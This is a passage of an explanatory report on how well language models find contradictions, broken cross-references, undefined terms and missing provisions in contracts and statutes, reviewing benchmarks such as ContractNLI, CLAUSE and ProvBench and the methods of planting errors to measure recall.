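# How well language models find conflicting clauses in contracts and statutes, and what this implies for checking AI model specifications

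## What does it mean for a contract or a statute to conflict with itself?

A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce, and a statute is a law that a legislature has passed. Both are collections of written rules. In a long document, two rules may give opposite instructions for the same event, or a rule may refer to another that no longer exists or use an undefined term. Lawyers read the document for such defects before anyone signs or enacts it, and some now use a language model for part of that reading.

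A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, which enables it to answer questions about a document. A model specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, is a document that states how an AI model should behave. Like a contract, it consists of rules, with exceptions and priorities among them, so in principle it can have the same flaws. "Provision" here means a clause of a contract, a section of a statute or a single rule in a model specification.

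### How the documents are built

In *How to Read a Contract*, the law professor Scott Burnham (2002) describes a common layout for contracts. The title and the names of the parties come first, sometimes with recitals that give the background to the deal. Definitions come next, followed by the operative provisions, which are the main part of the contract. These set out what each party promises to do and the events that must happen before a promise falls due. Near the end comes the boilerplate, which contains terms found in almost every contract, such as which country's law applies or whether changes must be in writing. Schedules, which contain annexed documents, come after the signatures, according to teaching notes from Sofia University.

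Defined terms and cross-references tie these parts together. A defined term is a word or phrase, usually capitalised, to which the document gives a fixed meaning. That meaning holds wherever the definition applies, even if it differs from everyday usage, as the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* explains for bills in the US Congress. A cross-reference, such as "subject to clause 12", points from one provision to another. A reader can therefore seldom work out what a clause requires from that clause alone. Burnham calls reading contracts nonlinear for this reason, and advises setting the definitions aside at first and returning to each one when an operative clause uses it.

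Statutes have the same parts in a different order. *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026), from the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, gives the template that the office starts from when it drafts bills for the US House of Representatives. The general rule comes first, then the exceptions, then special rules for people or things to which the main message applies differently. Transitional rules, definitions and, where necessary, an effective date come later. An exception therefore states the opposite of the general rule by design. For example, "a driver may not run a red light" and "an ambulance driver answering a call may run a red light" look incompatible side by side, but together they make a coherent law.

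Provisions that affect one another can also be far apart. In British Acts, definitions are generally in an "Interpretation" section at the end of the Act or of the relevant Part, although drafters increasingly move key terms to the beginning, as Law Wales' *The layout of an Act* notes. Schedules at the very end contain technical detail that would interrupt the main text.

Amending a statute adds a further difficulty, and it happens often. Most new Acts of the UK Parliament amend earlier ones, according to Oxford University Press' *Guidance on how to use a statute book*. In US practice, words that a bill adds to an existing statute become part of that statute. A reference to "section 5" in the added words therefore means section 5 of the statute, not of the bill, and the statute's definitions apply to the added words too. A drafter who thinks only of the bill can create a wrong cross-reference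 or pick up an unintended definition.

Anyone checking a statute also needs to know which version they are reading and when each rule applies. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel warns that section numbers and cross-references usually differ between a US law as Congress passed it and the same law in the United States Code, which arranges laws by subject. A checker who mixes the two will report broken references that are correct in the right version. According to Law Wales, transitional provisions specify when the old legislation still applies and when the new legislation replaces it, so two incompatible rules can both be valid for different periods.

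### Five defects and a sample agreement

The following extract comes from an invented agreement between a Supplier and a Customer. The agreement ends at clause 13, and the omitted clauses do not help resolve the problems below.

| Clause | Wording | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Each invoice falls due 30 days after its date. | Contradiction with clause 7 |
| 7 | Each invoice falls due 45 days after its date. | Contradiction with clause 3 |
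| 9 | Either party may terminate this agreement under clause 14.2. | Broken cross-reference |
| 11 | The Supplier's liability shall not exceed the Liability Cap. | Undefined term |
| 12 | Notwithstanding clause 3, the Customer need not pay a disputed invoice until the parties resolve the dispute. | None |
| 13 | The Customer shall return all confidential papers on expiry. | Missing provision: the agreement states no term |

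A **contradiction** occurs when two provisions apply to the same situation, nobody can follow both, and nothing else in the document or in the rules for reading it reconciles them. *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses* (Ichida and Meneguzzi, 2020) gives a simple example, in which one clause requires all companies to pay a tax and another forbids company X to pay it. The contradiction between clauses 3 and 7 is less obvious. A Customer who pays on day 20 complies with both, but an invoice still unpaid on day 40 is overdue under clause 3 and not yet due under clause 7, so it is unclear whether the Supplier can charge interest.

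In a **harmful overlap**, by contrast, two provisions cover the same subject and a party can comply with both, but the differences between them leave their effect in doubt. The sample agreement has no example, but it would if one clause required notice of termination by email and another by registered post. A careful party would send both. A party that sent only the email would have complied with one clause but could not be sure that the notice was valid. Repeating a provision does no harm at signing, but it creates a risk that someone will later change one copy and forget the other. Clauses 3 and 7 could easily have begun as copies of the same provision.

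Researchers draw the line between conflict and overlap in different places. In the collection of conflicting clauses that Ichida and Meneguzzi used, an obligation set against a permission counts as a conflict. But if one clause says that the Supplier must insure the goods and another says that it may, a Supplier that insures them complies with both. Under the stricter definition given here, that pair is an overlap unless the second clause also means that the Supplier is free not to insure.

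Clause 9 contains a **broken cross-reference** because it refers to clause 14.2, which does not exist. We can't tell from the text whether somebody deleted clause 14.2 or the grounds for termination are now under another number. A cross-reference can also point to the wrong clause, in which case the number looks correct because the clause exists.

"Liability Cap" is capitalised in clause 11 like a defined term, but the agreement does not define it, so the parties cannot tell whether the limit is ten thousand dollars or ten million. This seems to be the most common form of a **misused or undefined term**. *ContractScrub*, a test of the final check that transactional lawyers call scrubbing, covers several others. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on training language models, lists some of them: capitalised terms without a definition, defined terms that appear without their capitals, and references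 to the wrong party. A missing capital can leave a reader unsure whether "services" means the Services listed in a schedule or services in general.

A **missing provision** is something a document needs or refers to but does not contain. An omission is not necessarily a defect, because the law supplies many terms that the parties leave out. In Burnham's example, a sales contract fixes dates for delivery and payment but does not specify what happens if the buyer fails to pay. A default rule of contract law fills the gap by letting the seller sue for the money. The gap in Clause 13 is more serious, because the Customer's duty begins "on expiry" and the agreement does not specify when, or even whether, it expires.

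The problems in clauses 9, 11 and 13 could all be called missing provisions, but separate labels are useful because a reviewer finds each one differently. In clauses 9 and 11, the reviewer can look up a numbered cross-reference or a capitalised phrase. The gap in clause 13 is easier to miss because only two ordinary words point to it.

Clause 12 is not a defect. Its phrase "notwithstanding clause 3" means "despite clause 3", so clause 12 governs disputed invoices and clause 3 governs the rest. Without that phrase, the two would seem incompatible, because clause 3 makes every invoice due in 30 days and clause 12 allows the Customer not to pay some of them. Lawyers also use other signals, such as definitions and general rules of interpretation, to reconcile apparent conflicts. If a drafter fixed the contradiction between clauses 3 and 7 by deleting clause 3, clause 12 would be left with a broken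 cross-reference, because it refers to clause 3 and not clause 7.

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a large set of altered contracts for testing language models, uses a different classification with five categories: ambiguity, omission, misaligned terminology, structural flaws and inconsistencies. Ambiguity means that a single provision has more than one meaning. The other four correspond roughly to missing provisions, misused terms, broken cross-references and contradictions. Overlap has no category of its own. The paper also separates conflicts inside a document from conflicts with outside law. A contract that sets a 45-day payment period throughout has no internal defect, even if a statute forbids any period longer than 30 days.

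### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a review has gone. Recall is the share of the real defects that the review finds. Precision is the share of the reported defects that are real. In symbols, with TP for real defects reported, FN for real defects missed and FP for false alarms, meaning reported defects that turn out not to be defects:

- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- precision = TP / (TP + FP)

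The sample agreement has four defects, if the clash between clauses 3 and 7 counts as one. Suppose a reviewer reports that clash, the broken pointer in clause 9, and a conflict between clauses 3 and 12 that doesn't exist. Two of the three reports are right, so precision is 67%. The reviewer found two of the four defects, so recall is 50%.

Neither precision nor recall means much alone, because it is easy to raise one at the expense of the other. A reviewer who reports twelve problems, including the four real ones, has 100% recall but only 33% precision. A reviewer who reports only clause 9 has 100% precision but only 25% recall.

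The numbers also depend on what counts as finding a defect. Roy Choudhury and colleagues use one measure that counts a hit when the passage a model reports shares at least one sentence with the passage containing the defect. A model that reported clause 3 because it wrongly thought clause 12 contradicted it would get credit for finding clause 3's real conflict with clause 7. They therefore score the model's explanation separately.

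### How common are drafting errors in signed contracts?

In June 2026, Spellbook, a Toronto company that sells contract-review software, published *Humans Hallucinate Too. 60% of SEC-Filed Contracts Contain Errors*. The company ran its own review tool on 3,019 signed agreements that more than 500 companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2005 and 2026. The tool flagged drafting issues in 60% of the contracts, with 3,661 issues in total, or about 1.2 per contract.

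Most of the issues were minor. Spellbook gave its highest severity grade to 94 of the 3,661 issues, those that change the meaning of an agreement in a substantially negative way for at least one party. Accounts of this figure differ, partly because the company's introduction says that "one in 40 was high-risk" just after a sentence about contracts. The fraction refers to issues, since 94 out of 3,661 is 2.6%, or about one in 40. *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors* (Carolino, 2026) also reports 2.5% as a share of errors. There were 3.1 high-risk issues per 100 contracts, and since one contract can contain several, at most 3.1% of the contracts had any.

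Spellbook's press release, *Humans Hallucinate too. 60% of Public Company Contracts Contain Errors* (2026), gives a much higher figure of 40% for high-risk issues, which would be more than 1,400. The release uses a looser definition that includes anything serious enough to change a clause's meaning or how it operates, and it gives no count to support the percentage. The 94 in the full study is the better number to use.

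Several of the published examples resemble the conflicts in the sample agreement. Two are contradictions. A mining company's loan agreement gave the borrowing limit as $1,560,000 in words and $1,750,000 in figures, and a purchase agreement sent every dispute to the Texas courts and, immediately afterwards, to binding arbitration. Another loan agreement imposed a higher interest rate on default but never stated the rate, which is a missing provision. One example fits none of the five kinds well. A technology company's notes begin to accrue interest on the date they mature, thirty years later. No other clause contradicts this provision and no pointer is broken, but the provision defeats its own purpose because the notes earn no interest before they mature.

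It is unclear how far to trust the 60%. Spellbook calls its numbers a floor because it ran the tool in a conservative mode and excluded references to documents missing from the filings. That argument accounts for defects the tool missed but not for false alarms, which would inflate the count, and the study doesn't report the tool's precision. If a quarter of the reported issues were false alarms, about 2,750 real ones would remain. The company also says it counted only objective mistakes, but its working definition includes ambiguities and clauses that "may not work as written", on which careful lawyers could disagree. Spellbook also has a commercial interest in the findings, since its chief executive, Stevenson (2026), cites the study in *Introducing Proofread* to promote a tool that looks for undefined terms and broken cross-references.

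People who do not sell software also support the general picture. Solum (2026), in *Legal Theory Bookworm*, recommends *Contract Hazards*, a book by the law professors Stephen Choi, Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott on sovereign bonds, mergers and syndicated loans. According to the description he reprints, flawed terms result from how lawyers assemble contracts, under pressure and often from recycled text, and are not rare mistakes. Some lawyers repair the flaws, and others exploit them when a deal fails. The description makes Spellbook's finding more believable, but it gives no error rate that could confirm the 60%.

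## Can a model tell whether two given provisions contradict each other?

In the easiest version of the task, the model is given two pieces of text and only has to decide how they relate. A model that cannot do this has little chance of finding conflicts in a whole contract, and even a model that can may miss them.

### The entailment test

Researchers call this task natural language inference, or an entailment test. The model receives a text and a statement and chooses one of three labels. "Entailment" means the text supports the statement, "contradiction" means the text rules it out, and "neutral" or "not mentioned" means the text does neither. Researchers compare the model's label with a human annotator's.

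In the examples below, the text is the six quoted clauses of the sample agreement.

| Statement | Correct label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is a limit on the Supplier's liability. | Supported | Clause 11 limits it to the Liability Cap. |
| The Customer may keep some confidential papers after the agreement expires. | Contradicted | Clause 13 requires the Customer to return all of them on expiry. |
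| The Customer may show confidential papers to its accountant. | Not settled | None of the six clauses covers who may see the papers. |

To label the second statement, a reader has to find clause 13, match "keep" with "return" and "some" with "all", and recognize that the two sentences cannot both hold, because a Customer that must return all the papers is not free to keep some. The first statement is easier to label, but a model can label it correctly without noticing that the agreement never defines the Liability Cap.

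None of the three labels is right for a fourth statement, "Each invoice falls due 30 days after its date", because clause 3 supports it and clause 7 contradicts it. The test only works if the text is consistent. To find a conflict inside a document, a reviewer has to use one clause as the text and another as the statement. With clause 3 as the text and clause 7 as the statement, the correct label is "contradiction".

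The labels depend on ordinary reading, not strict logic. Ichida and Meneguzzi repeat a standard example in which the text is that several airlines in a poll saw their costs grow, and the statement is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Most people would accept the statement, although an airline's costs can rise without the airline reporting it. This standard is reasonable for everyday English, but in a contract the difference between having higher costs and reporting them could decide a dispute.

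### Early work on conflicting clauses

The first attempts on contracts did not use entailment. Ichida and Meneguzzi's paper describes a 2017 system by Aires and colleagues that looked for sentences with a named party, a verb such as "shall" or "may", and an action, then applied fixed rules to pairs of these sentences. For example, a prohibition on doing something conflicted with an obligation or a permission to do it.

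Aires and colleagues also built the Norm Conflict Dataset, in which a "norm" is a sentence that requires, permits or forbids something. A web tool showed a person a random clause from a real business contract, and the person wrote a second clause that conflicted with it. The dataset has a few hundred conflicting pairs at most. Some pairs differ only in the verb, such as "may be amended" and "shall not be amended". Others have the same verb but different details, such as two clauses that require a company to deliver the same prototype, one by 1 May and the other by 12 June.

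Ichida and Meneguzzi had too few pairs of contract clauses to train a model, so they used 570,000 pairs of everyday sentences, many of them about people playing sport or driving cars. The model labelled 82.1% of the everyday test pairs correctly. They then ran it on the conflicting contract clauses without further training, and reported scores for individual pairs but no overall accuracy.

The model did well when one clause contained an obvious "not". When one clause said a company will own certain rights and another said it shall not own them, the model gave contradiction a probability of 0.94. But when one clause put an arbitration in Tampa and the other put it in St. Petersburg, the model gave 0.92 to entailment and 0.02 to contradiction. These two clauses are almost identical, and the researchers concluded that the model relied on keywords such as "shall" and "not". Clauses 3 and 7 of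 the sample agreement also differ in only one detail, the number of days.

The model's answers also depended on the order of the clauses. It often missed a contradiction when the "not" was in the first clause, even though order does not affect whether two clauses contradict each other.

One of its apparent errors is arguably correct. It gave entailment a score of 0.96 for the pair "shall be responsible for all property taxes" and "may be responsible" for them. The dataset lists this pair as a conflict, but under the stricter definition used here it is an overlap.

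### ContractNLI and its rare contradictions

Koreeda and Manning (2021) applied the entailment test to whole contracts in *ContractNLI*. They collected 607 non-disclosure agreements, in which one party promises to keep another's information secret, and wrote 17 statements to test against each agreement. A typical statement is that the party receiving the information may copy some of it in some circumstances. The model must choose one of the three labels and, unless the answer is "not mentioned", pick out the sentences that justify it. A computational linguist chose the labels with help from two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paralegals reviewed the statements.

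Koreeda and Manning trained a model called Span NLI BERT on 423 of the contracts and tested it on 123 others. Its accuracy was 87.5%, but it did much worse on contradictions. Its score there was 0.357 on a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall and is low if either of them is low:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reviewer in the earlier example, with 67% precision and 50% recall, has an F1 of 0.57.

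A model can have high accuracy and still miss contradictions, because contradictions are rare. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2,091 judgments in the test set include 968 supported statements, 903 not mentioned and only 220 contradicted. A model that never answered "contradiction" but got everything else right would be 89.5% accurate, which is better than Span NLI BERT.

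Koreeda and Manning calculate F1 separately for each of the 17 statements and then take the average, so an F1 of 0.357 does not mean that the model found 36% of the contradictions. A statement that only a few contracts contradict counts as much as one that many contradict, and a couple of mistakes on it can pull the average down.

Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, gave the same test to ten recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Unlike Span NLI BERT, these models were not trained on the task. The table compares four of them with the 2021 results.

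| Model | Accuracy | F1 on contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label for each statement (2021) | 67.4% | 0.083 |
| Span NLI BERT, trained on the task (2021) | 87.5% | 0.357 |
| Gemma-4 26B (2026) | 81.2% | 0.443 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B (2026) | 79.3% | 0.422 |
| Qwen-3.6 35B (2026) | 76.0% | 0.330 |
| Ministral-3 3B (2026) | 57.5% | 0.110 |

Gemma-4 26B, the best of the ten, is less accurate overall than the trained model from 2021 but better on contradictions. Still, 0.443 is a weak score for a task that supplies both the contract and the statement. Baratov and colleagues ran compressed versions of the models to fit on ordinary hardware, which may have reduced their accuracy. They also checked whether each model gave lower probabilities to its wrong labels than to its right ones. For contradictions, only the two smaller Gemma models did so reliably. A lawyer using one of the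 others could not simply discard low-probability answers and trust the rest.

The prompt and setup probably matter too. *HARDEN* (2026), a paper on making test questions harder without changing their answers, reports accuracies of only 70.5% to 72.9% for the models it tests on ContractNLI.

Commercial models do somewhat better, though there is less evidence. Zhang and colleagues took one statement from each of 30 test contracts and tested ten models on each statement twelve times. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right label 86.7% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 76.4%. The gap may be partly luck, since Sonnet was right all twelve times on 24 statements and Astra on 22. On one statement from each of the remaining 93 contracts, Sonnet scored 84.7%. These figures combine all three labels, and a random sample of 30 statements would contain only about three contradictions, so they are weak evidence of how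 well the models recognize contradictions.

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. Astra gave the same wrong label all twelve times on six of the 30 statements, and Sonnet did so on one. On the 93 additional contracts, Sonnet gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 statements, and was wrong on six of those.

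Small changes to the request also affected the answers. In one comparison, researchers asked the model to label all 17 statements, with the label of interest either first or last. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give that label last instead of first, 12 of its 90 answers changed from right to wrong and two changed from wrong to right.

Some of the persistent errors could be labeling mistakes in the dataset. Zhang and colleagues scored every answer against the 2021 labels and did not have the contracts relabeled. Koreeda and Manning used one main annotator and reported no rate of disagreement between annotators, so there is no estimate of how many labels are wrong.

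### Exceptions and evidence

Koreeda and Manning also found that exceptions were one cause of their model's errors. A contract may forbid the recipient to disclose information to anyone "except its employees", so the general rule alone gives the wrong answer about employees. For each statement, they measured accuracy on whichever label, supported or contradicted, was less common. Accuracy was 77% without an exception and 40% with an exception in the same sentence. When the exception was elsewhere in the contract, accuracy fell from 72% to zero.

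The last two figures come from few cases and an old model, so their exact values mean little. But the cause applies to conflict checking in general. In the sample agreement, a model that reads clause 3 and ignores "notwithstanding" in clause 12 will report a contradiction that does not exist.

Koreeda and Manning expected definitions to cause trouble too, since a statement about sharing information with third parties may depend on who counts as a "Representative". They found no drop in accuracy. However, every case with such a definition had the more common label, so a model that ignored the definition and guessed that label would also have done well.

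The other cause was that the model had to find the right passage. In a simpler, two-label version of the test, its F1 on contradictions was 0.49 when it read the whole contract and 0.62 when the researchers gave it just the relevant sentences. A model that is given two clauses to compare doesn't have to search for them, so it will tend to score higher on supplied pairs than on whole contracts.

### Finding a clause and applying a rule

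Other well-known legal datasets measure related skills, and it is easy to mistake a high score on them for an ability to find conflicts.

*CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) is a collection of 510 commercial contracts with 13,101 labelled clauses in 41 categories, such as governing law and renewal term. Law students labelled the clauses after 70 to 100 hours of training, and experienced lawyers checked their work. A model must highlight the words that belong to each category. In 2021, the best model had 44% precision at 80% recall, so more than half of what it highlighted was irrelevant.

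If a contract chose English law in one clause and Texas law in another, a model could answer perfectly on CUAD by highlighting both clauses, without noticing that they disagree. For conflict checking, CUAD has mainly been used as a source of real contracts. Researchers have planted errors in contracts from both CUAD and ContractNLI.

*LEGALBENCH* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tasks from 36 sources, and legal professionals designed or contributed many of the tasks. In the tasks adapted from ContractNLI, the model reads a contract excerpt and decides only whether it supports a given statement. The correct answer is "no" both for excerpts that contradict the statement and for random excerpts on another subject. A model could therefore get a perfect score without distinguishing contradictions from irrelevant passages.

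Recent LegalBench scores are high and close together. *Thomson*, a Thomson Reuters paper, reports averages from 76.8% to 84.3% for ten large models, two of them the company's own. Gemma 4 31B, which the company tested as a small model, scored 83.1%, above Claude Opus 4.8 at 81.8%. The average covers many kinds of legal task and no longer separates strong models from weaker ones very well. It also does not report contradictions separately.

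LegalBench also includes tasks from SARA, a dataset of US tax cases that Holzenberger and colleagues released in 2020. Each case consists of facts and a statement about how a section of the tax statute applies to them, and the model decides whether the statement is correct. *LOGicalThought* (2025), a paper on combining language models with formal logic, gives two sample statements. One is that a certain subsection does not apply to Alice's employment in 2017. The other is that a head of household with a taxable income of $194,512 does not have to pay $57,509 in tax under another subsection.

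To check the second statement, a model has to find the right tax bracket and calculate the amount. A wrong answer may come from misreading a rule or from an arithmetic mistake. The model is applying the statute to facts and never has to compare one section with another.

### Comparing clauses with legal provisions

*PROVBENCH* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, because both texts in each pair are rules. It contains 3,550 clauses for Chinese contracts, about 40% of them written by GPT-4o, and 663 legal provisions to check them against. Five trained annotators matched each clause with its three most relevant provisions and labelled each pair "entailment" or "contradiction". The benchmark tests for conflict with outside law, not within a contract.

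The researchers gave the models the correct provisions and tested only whether they could spot contradictions, which made up 568 of the 1,344 test pairs. Smaller models that the researchers had trained on the dataset found about 90% of the contradictions. Without such training, OpenAI's o1 found 62% and DeepSeek-R1 found 71%. Both also reported contradictions where there were none, and about 29% of those o1 reported were false alarms. Both models are now out of date, so these scores are better evidence of what models could do in early 2025 than of what current models can do.

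The paper's worked example suggests some labels may be questionable. In it, a loan contract lets the lender charge interest for the full term even if the borrower repays early. Under article 677 of the Chinese Civil Code, interest runs only for the actual period of the loan "unless otherwise agreed by the parties". Shen and colleagues present the answer "contradiction" as a success. But the parties have agreed otherwise, which the article expressly allows. A court might reject the clause for some other reason, but on the quoted wording, the exception resolves the apparent conflict.

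The same example shows a problem with having only two labels. The trained model labels a provision about borrowers who spend a loan on the wrong purpose "entailment", although that provision neither supports nor forbids a charge for early repayment, so "entailment" in ProvBench can mean only that two provisions don't conflict.

Newer models are not always better at this kind of check. Wardas (2026), in *LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts*, compared GPT-4.1 with four models that reason at length before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The four were better at rewriting legally invalid clauses but less precise at identifying them. These models now have successors, so the result may not hold for current models, but it is a reason to test each new model on the task itself.

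### A test statement is simpler than a second clause

Most of the ContractNLI statements are short sentences without exceptions or cross-references, whereas a real clause may have several of each. ContractNLI also uses the same 17 statements for every contract, so a model trained on them can learn the usual answer to each. When Koreeda and Manning replaced each statement with a meaningless symbol, their model's accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. It had apparently learned the usual answers more than it had learned to compare two texts. The 2026 models, which were not trained specifically for this task, cannot have learned the answers in the same way unless their training data included the published dataset.

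*Privacy Washing* (2026), a paper on contradictions in privacy policies, cites earlier findings that entailment models can rely on shared wording instead of reasoning, as the Tampa example suggests. It also notes that models trained on everyday sentences can score above 90% on tests of similar sentences but much lower on legal text. One such model scored 66% on a statute-law task in a 2023 competition.

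According to the same paper, no existing entailment dataset tests whether a single document contradicts itself. The Norm Conflict Dataset is the closest, but its annotators wrote each second clause while looking at the first. Real contradictions are more likely to arise when different people draft clauses at different times, and those clauses may share little wording.

In all of these tests, someone has also chosen the texts to compare. Even the 13 clauses of the sample agreement form 78 pairs, only one of which is a contradiction.

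## How can recall be measured when nobody knows all the errors?

To calculate recall, a tester needs to know how many real defects a document contains, and nobody knows that for a real contract. If a model reports nine genuine defects in a long supply agreement, its recall could be 90% or 30%, depending on how many it missed. A lawyer who reads the agreement first can't provide the total, because the lawyer will miss some too. A test such as ContractScrub therefore needs a list of known errors to score against.

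Researchers often get a list of known errors by inserting the errors themselves. Software engineers do something similar in mutation testing, where they add small faults to a program and count how many their tests catch.

### Planting errors step by step

A careful test of a contract reviewer would go roughly like this:

1. Choose a document with as few defects as possible. The sample agreement would need repairs first: a single payment period, a correct reference in clause 9, a definition of the Liability Cap and a stated term.
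2. List the kinds of defect to plant and decide how many of each to use.
3. Insert them. Not every change creates a defect. If only clause 3 sets a payment period, changing 30 days to 45 produces a different deal but a consistent one. To plant a contradiction, the tester has to leave clause 3 alone and add the 45-day period somewhere else.
4. Ask someone else to confirm that each plant is a genuine defect and that nothing elsewhere repairs it. If another clause says that clause 3 prevails in any conflict about payment, the new 45-day clause is only an apparent conflict, and a reviewer who ignores it is right.
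5. Keep unaltered copies as controls, and give the reviewer both versions without saying which is which.
6. Match the reviewer's reports to the plants. A report that quotes either payment clause should count, as long as the explanation identifies the clash.
7. Calculate recall for each kind of defect, since a good average can hide a kind that the reviewer never finds.

A report that matches no planted error may still be correct, because the original document may have had errors of its own. Planting errors therefore measures recall better than it measures precision. To count false alarms, someone has to read the unmatched reports and decide which describe real errors.

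### The CLAUSE dataset

Roy Choudhury and colleagues used this method on a large scale. Their dataset, CLAUSE, has 7,514 altered files containing 23,955 planted errors. The originals come from CUAD and ContractNLI, which together have about 1,100 contracts, so a typical contract appears in several altered versions.

The dataset has ten categories because each of the paper's five kinds of error can be a conflict within the contract or with outside law, usually U.S. law.

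Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google language model, wrote the alterations. The researchers gave it a role such as "financial contract auditor", a definition of the error and several examples, and told it to make five or six alterations per contract. For each alteration, it recorded the old and new wording, the location, and the clause or law that the new wording contradicted. In one of the examples, which closely resembles clauses 3 and 7 of the sample agreement, one section allows 45 days to pay an invoice and another charges late fees after 30 days.

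A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then accepted or rejected each alteration. For conflicts inside a contract, it received the altered passage, the passage supposedly in conflict with it and an explanation, but not the rest of the contract. It therefore could not detect an exception or a ranking of clauses elsewhere that resolved the conflict. The researchers also instructed it to reject any conflict that was weak, subtle or recognizable only with legal expertise, and to reject when in doubt. This probably removed many flawed alterations, but it would also have removed the difficult conflicts that a reviewer is most likely to miss.

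In the last check, one legal expert confirmed that the categories were relevant to real contracts, and three specialists in natural language processing (NLP) reviewed a sample of the planted conflicts. The specialists accepted 98.58% of the sample and almost never disagreed with one another. This is good evidence that a careful reader can see the conflicts, but weaker evidence that a lawyer would call them conflicts.

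The sample size is also unclear. The paper describes 13,275 plants as 25% of the dataset, but 13,275 is 55% of the published 23,955. The 25% may refer to a total of 53,100 before filtering, though the paper doesn't say so.

At least one of the paper's examples may not be a real conflict. The original contract defines "Content" to include text, music, photographs and video, and the altered version limits it to text and images. A later section grants the right to "publicly perform" the content, which presumes audio or video, according to the recorded explanation. But the narrower definition may just mean that the right covers less, and a person can perform a text by reading it aloud. A careful reviewer could reasonably leave the clause unflagged, and the scoring would count that as a miss.

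### When "yes" is almost always the answer

Roy Choudhury and colleagues set three tasks. In the first, a model reads an altered or unaltered contract and says whether it contains any discrepancy. In the second, it reads an altered contract and says whether the conflict is internal or with outside law. In the third, it quotes each faulty passage, explains the fault, and names any outside law the passage conflicts with.

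The table gives the yes/no results for CUAD contracts. Each range covers the ten categories, and the last row shows the approximate scores of a program that always answers "yes".

| Model | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90–96% | 48–50% | 47–50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72–85% | 36–53% | 46–55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47–62% | 27–39% | 32–36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7–72% | 7–44% | 9–41% |
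| Always "yes" | 100% | about 50% | about 50% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had very high recall, but its precision and accuracy imply that it also answered "yes" for about 95% of the unaltered contracts, which made up about half of the contracts in this task. Its F1 of 63% to 65% was the best of the four models but slightly below the roughly 66% that a program would get by always answering "yes".

Some of those answers about unaltered contracts may have been right, since real contracts contain errors. But the model answered "yes" about equally often whether or not a contract contained planted errors, so its answer gave almost no information about whether anyone had altered the contract.

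The low scores are also odd, because a model that noticed none of the planted errors would still be right about half the time, and GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time. Its scores imply that it answered "yes" for about 82% of the unaltered contracts and only about half of the altered ones. In one category, structural flaws that conflict with the law, Llama 3.3 70B was right 9% of the time, so reversing all its answers would have made it right 91% of the time. The altered and unaltered files may differ in some way besides the planted errors, such as length or formatting, or the scoring may contain a mistake. The paper doesn't discuss these low scores.

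The second task gave similarly weak results. The printed prompt allows two answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. Accuracy ranged from 47% to 64% on CUAD contracts and from 48% to 73% on ContractNLI contracts.

### Locating and explaining the plants

The third task is closer to what a lawyer needs. The next table shows the results for conflicts inside CUAD contracts when the prompt contained no worked example. "Missed" is the share of planted conflicts that matched none of the model's reports, and "unmatched" is the share of reports that matched no planted conflict.

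| Kind of plant | Gemini 2.5 Flash: missed | Gemini 2.5 Flash: unmatched | Gemini 2.0 Flash: missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash: unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 49% | 78% | 59% | 57% |
| Inconsistency | 55% | 80% | 59% | 54% |
| Misaligned terminology | 55% | 81% | 69% | 70% |
| Omission | 59% | 81% | 71% | 71% |
| Structural flaw | 43% | 76% | 49% | 45% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had recall above 90% on the yes/no question but located only 41% to 57% of these planted errors. About four in five of its reports matched no planted error, although some of those may have identified errors that were already in the contracts. GPT-4o-mini located 19% to 32% of the planted errors, and Llama 3.3 70B located 22% to 38%.

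Even these figures may be too high. One shared sentence is enough for a match, so a long quotation can match several planted errors at once, and a model that quoted the entire contract would match every planted error.

The researchers also added one worked example to the prompt. They write that this reduced the number of missed planted errors and increased the number of unmatched reports, but their detailed results mostly show the opposite. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of planted errors missed rose in all 20 comparisons and the share of unmatched reports fell in 18, so on these numbers the example made the model more cautious about reporting errors.

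GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the explanations from 0 to 5. Average grades ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity, but from 2.1 to 3.0 for accuracy and from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. A fluent explanation is therefore not a reliable sign that a defect is real. When models had to name the law that a clause violated, the best average was below 14%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was a filter, a test subject and a judge, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested on errors it had written. Conflicts that Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recognize as a filter never entered the test, which probably raised its score.

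Roy Choudhury and colleagues published the work in March 2026, but the four models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have replaced them all. The scores therefore give little idea of what current models can do. The doubtful planted errors and the unexplained difference between altered and unaltered contracts would still complicate a current model's scores on the same files.

### Writing the whole document from scratch

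One way to avoid unknown errors in the source documents is to create the documents as well as the planted errors. In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) had a model write 50 legal documents for an invented aerospace company. They planted six kinds of contradiction, including conflicting dates, conflicting numbers and reversals such as "remote work mandatory" and "remote work not permitted". The paper lists 48 contradictions within a single document and 56 between two documents.

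The researchers used three prompts to plant a contradiction. The model first picked a specific, factual sentence, then wrote a sentence that directly contradicted it, and then worked the new sentence into the text. The researchers banned words such as "however", "although" and "may", which could have turned the contradiction into an exception. They also rejected documents in which the new sentence made the text noticeably less predictable to another language model, a sign that the sentence did not fit.

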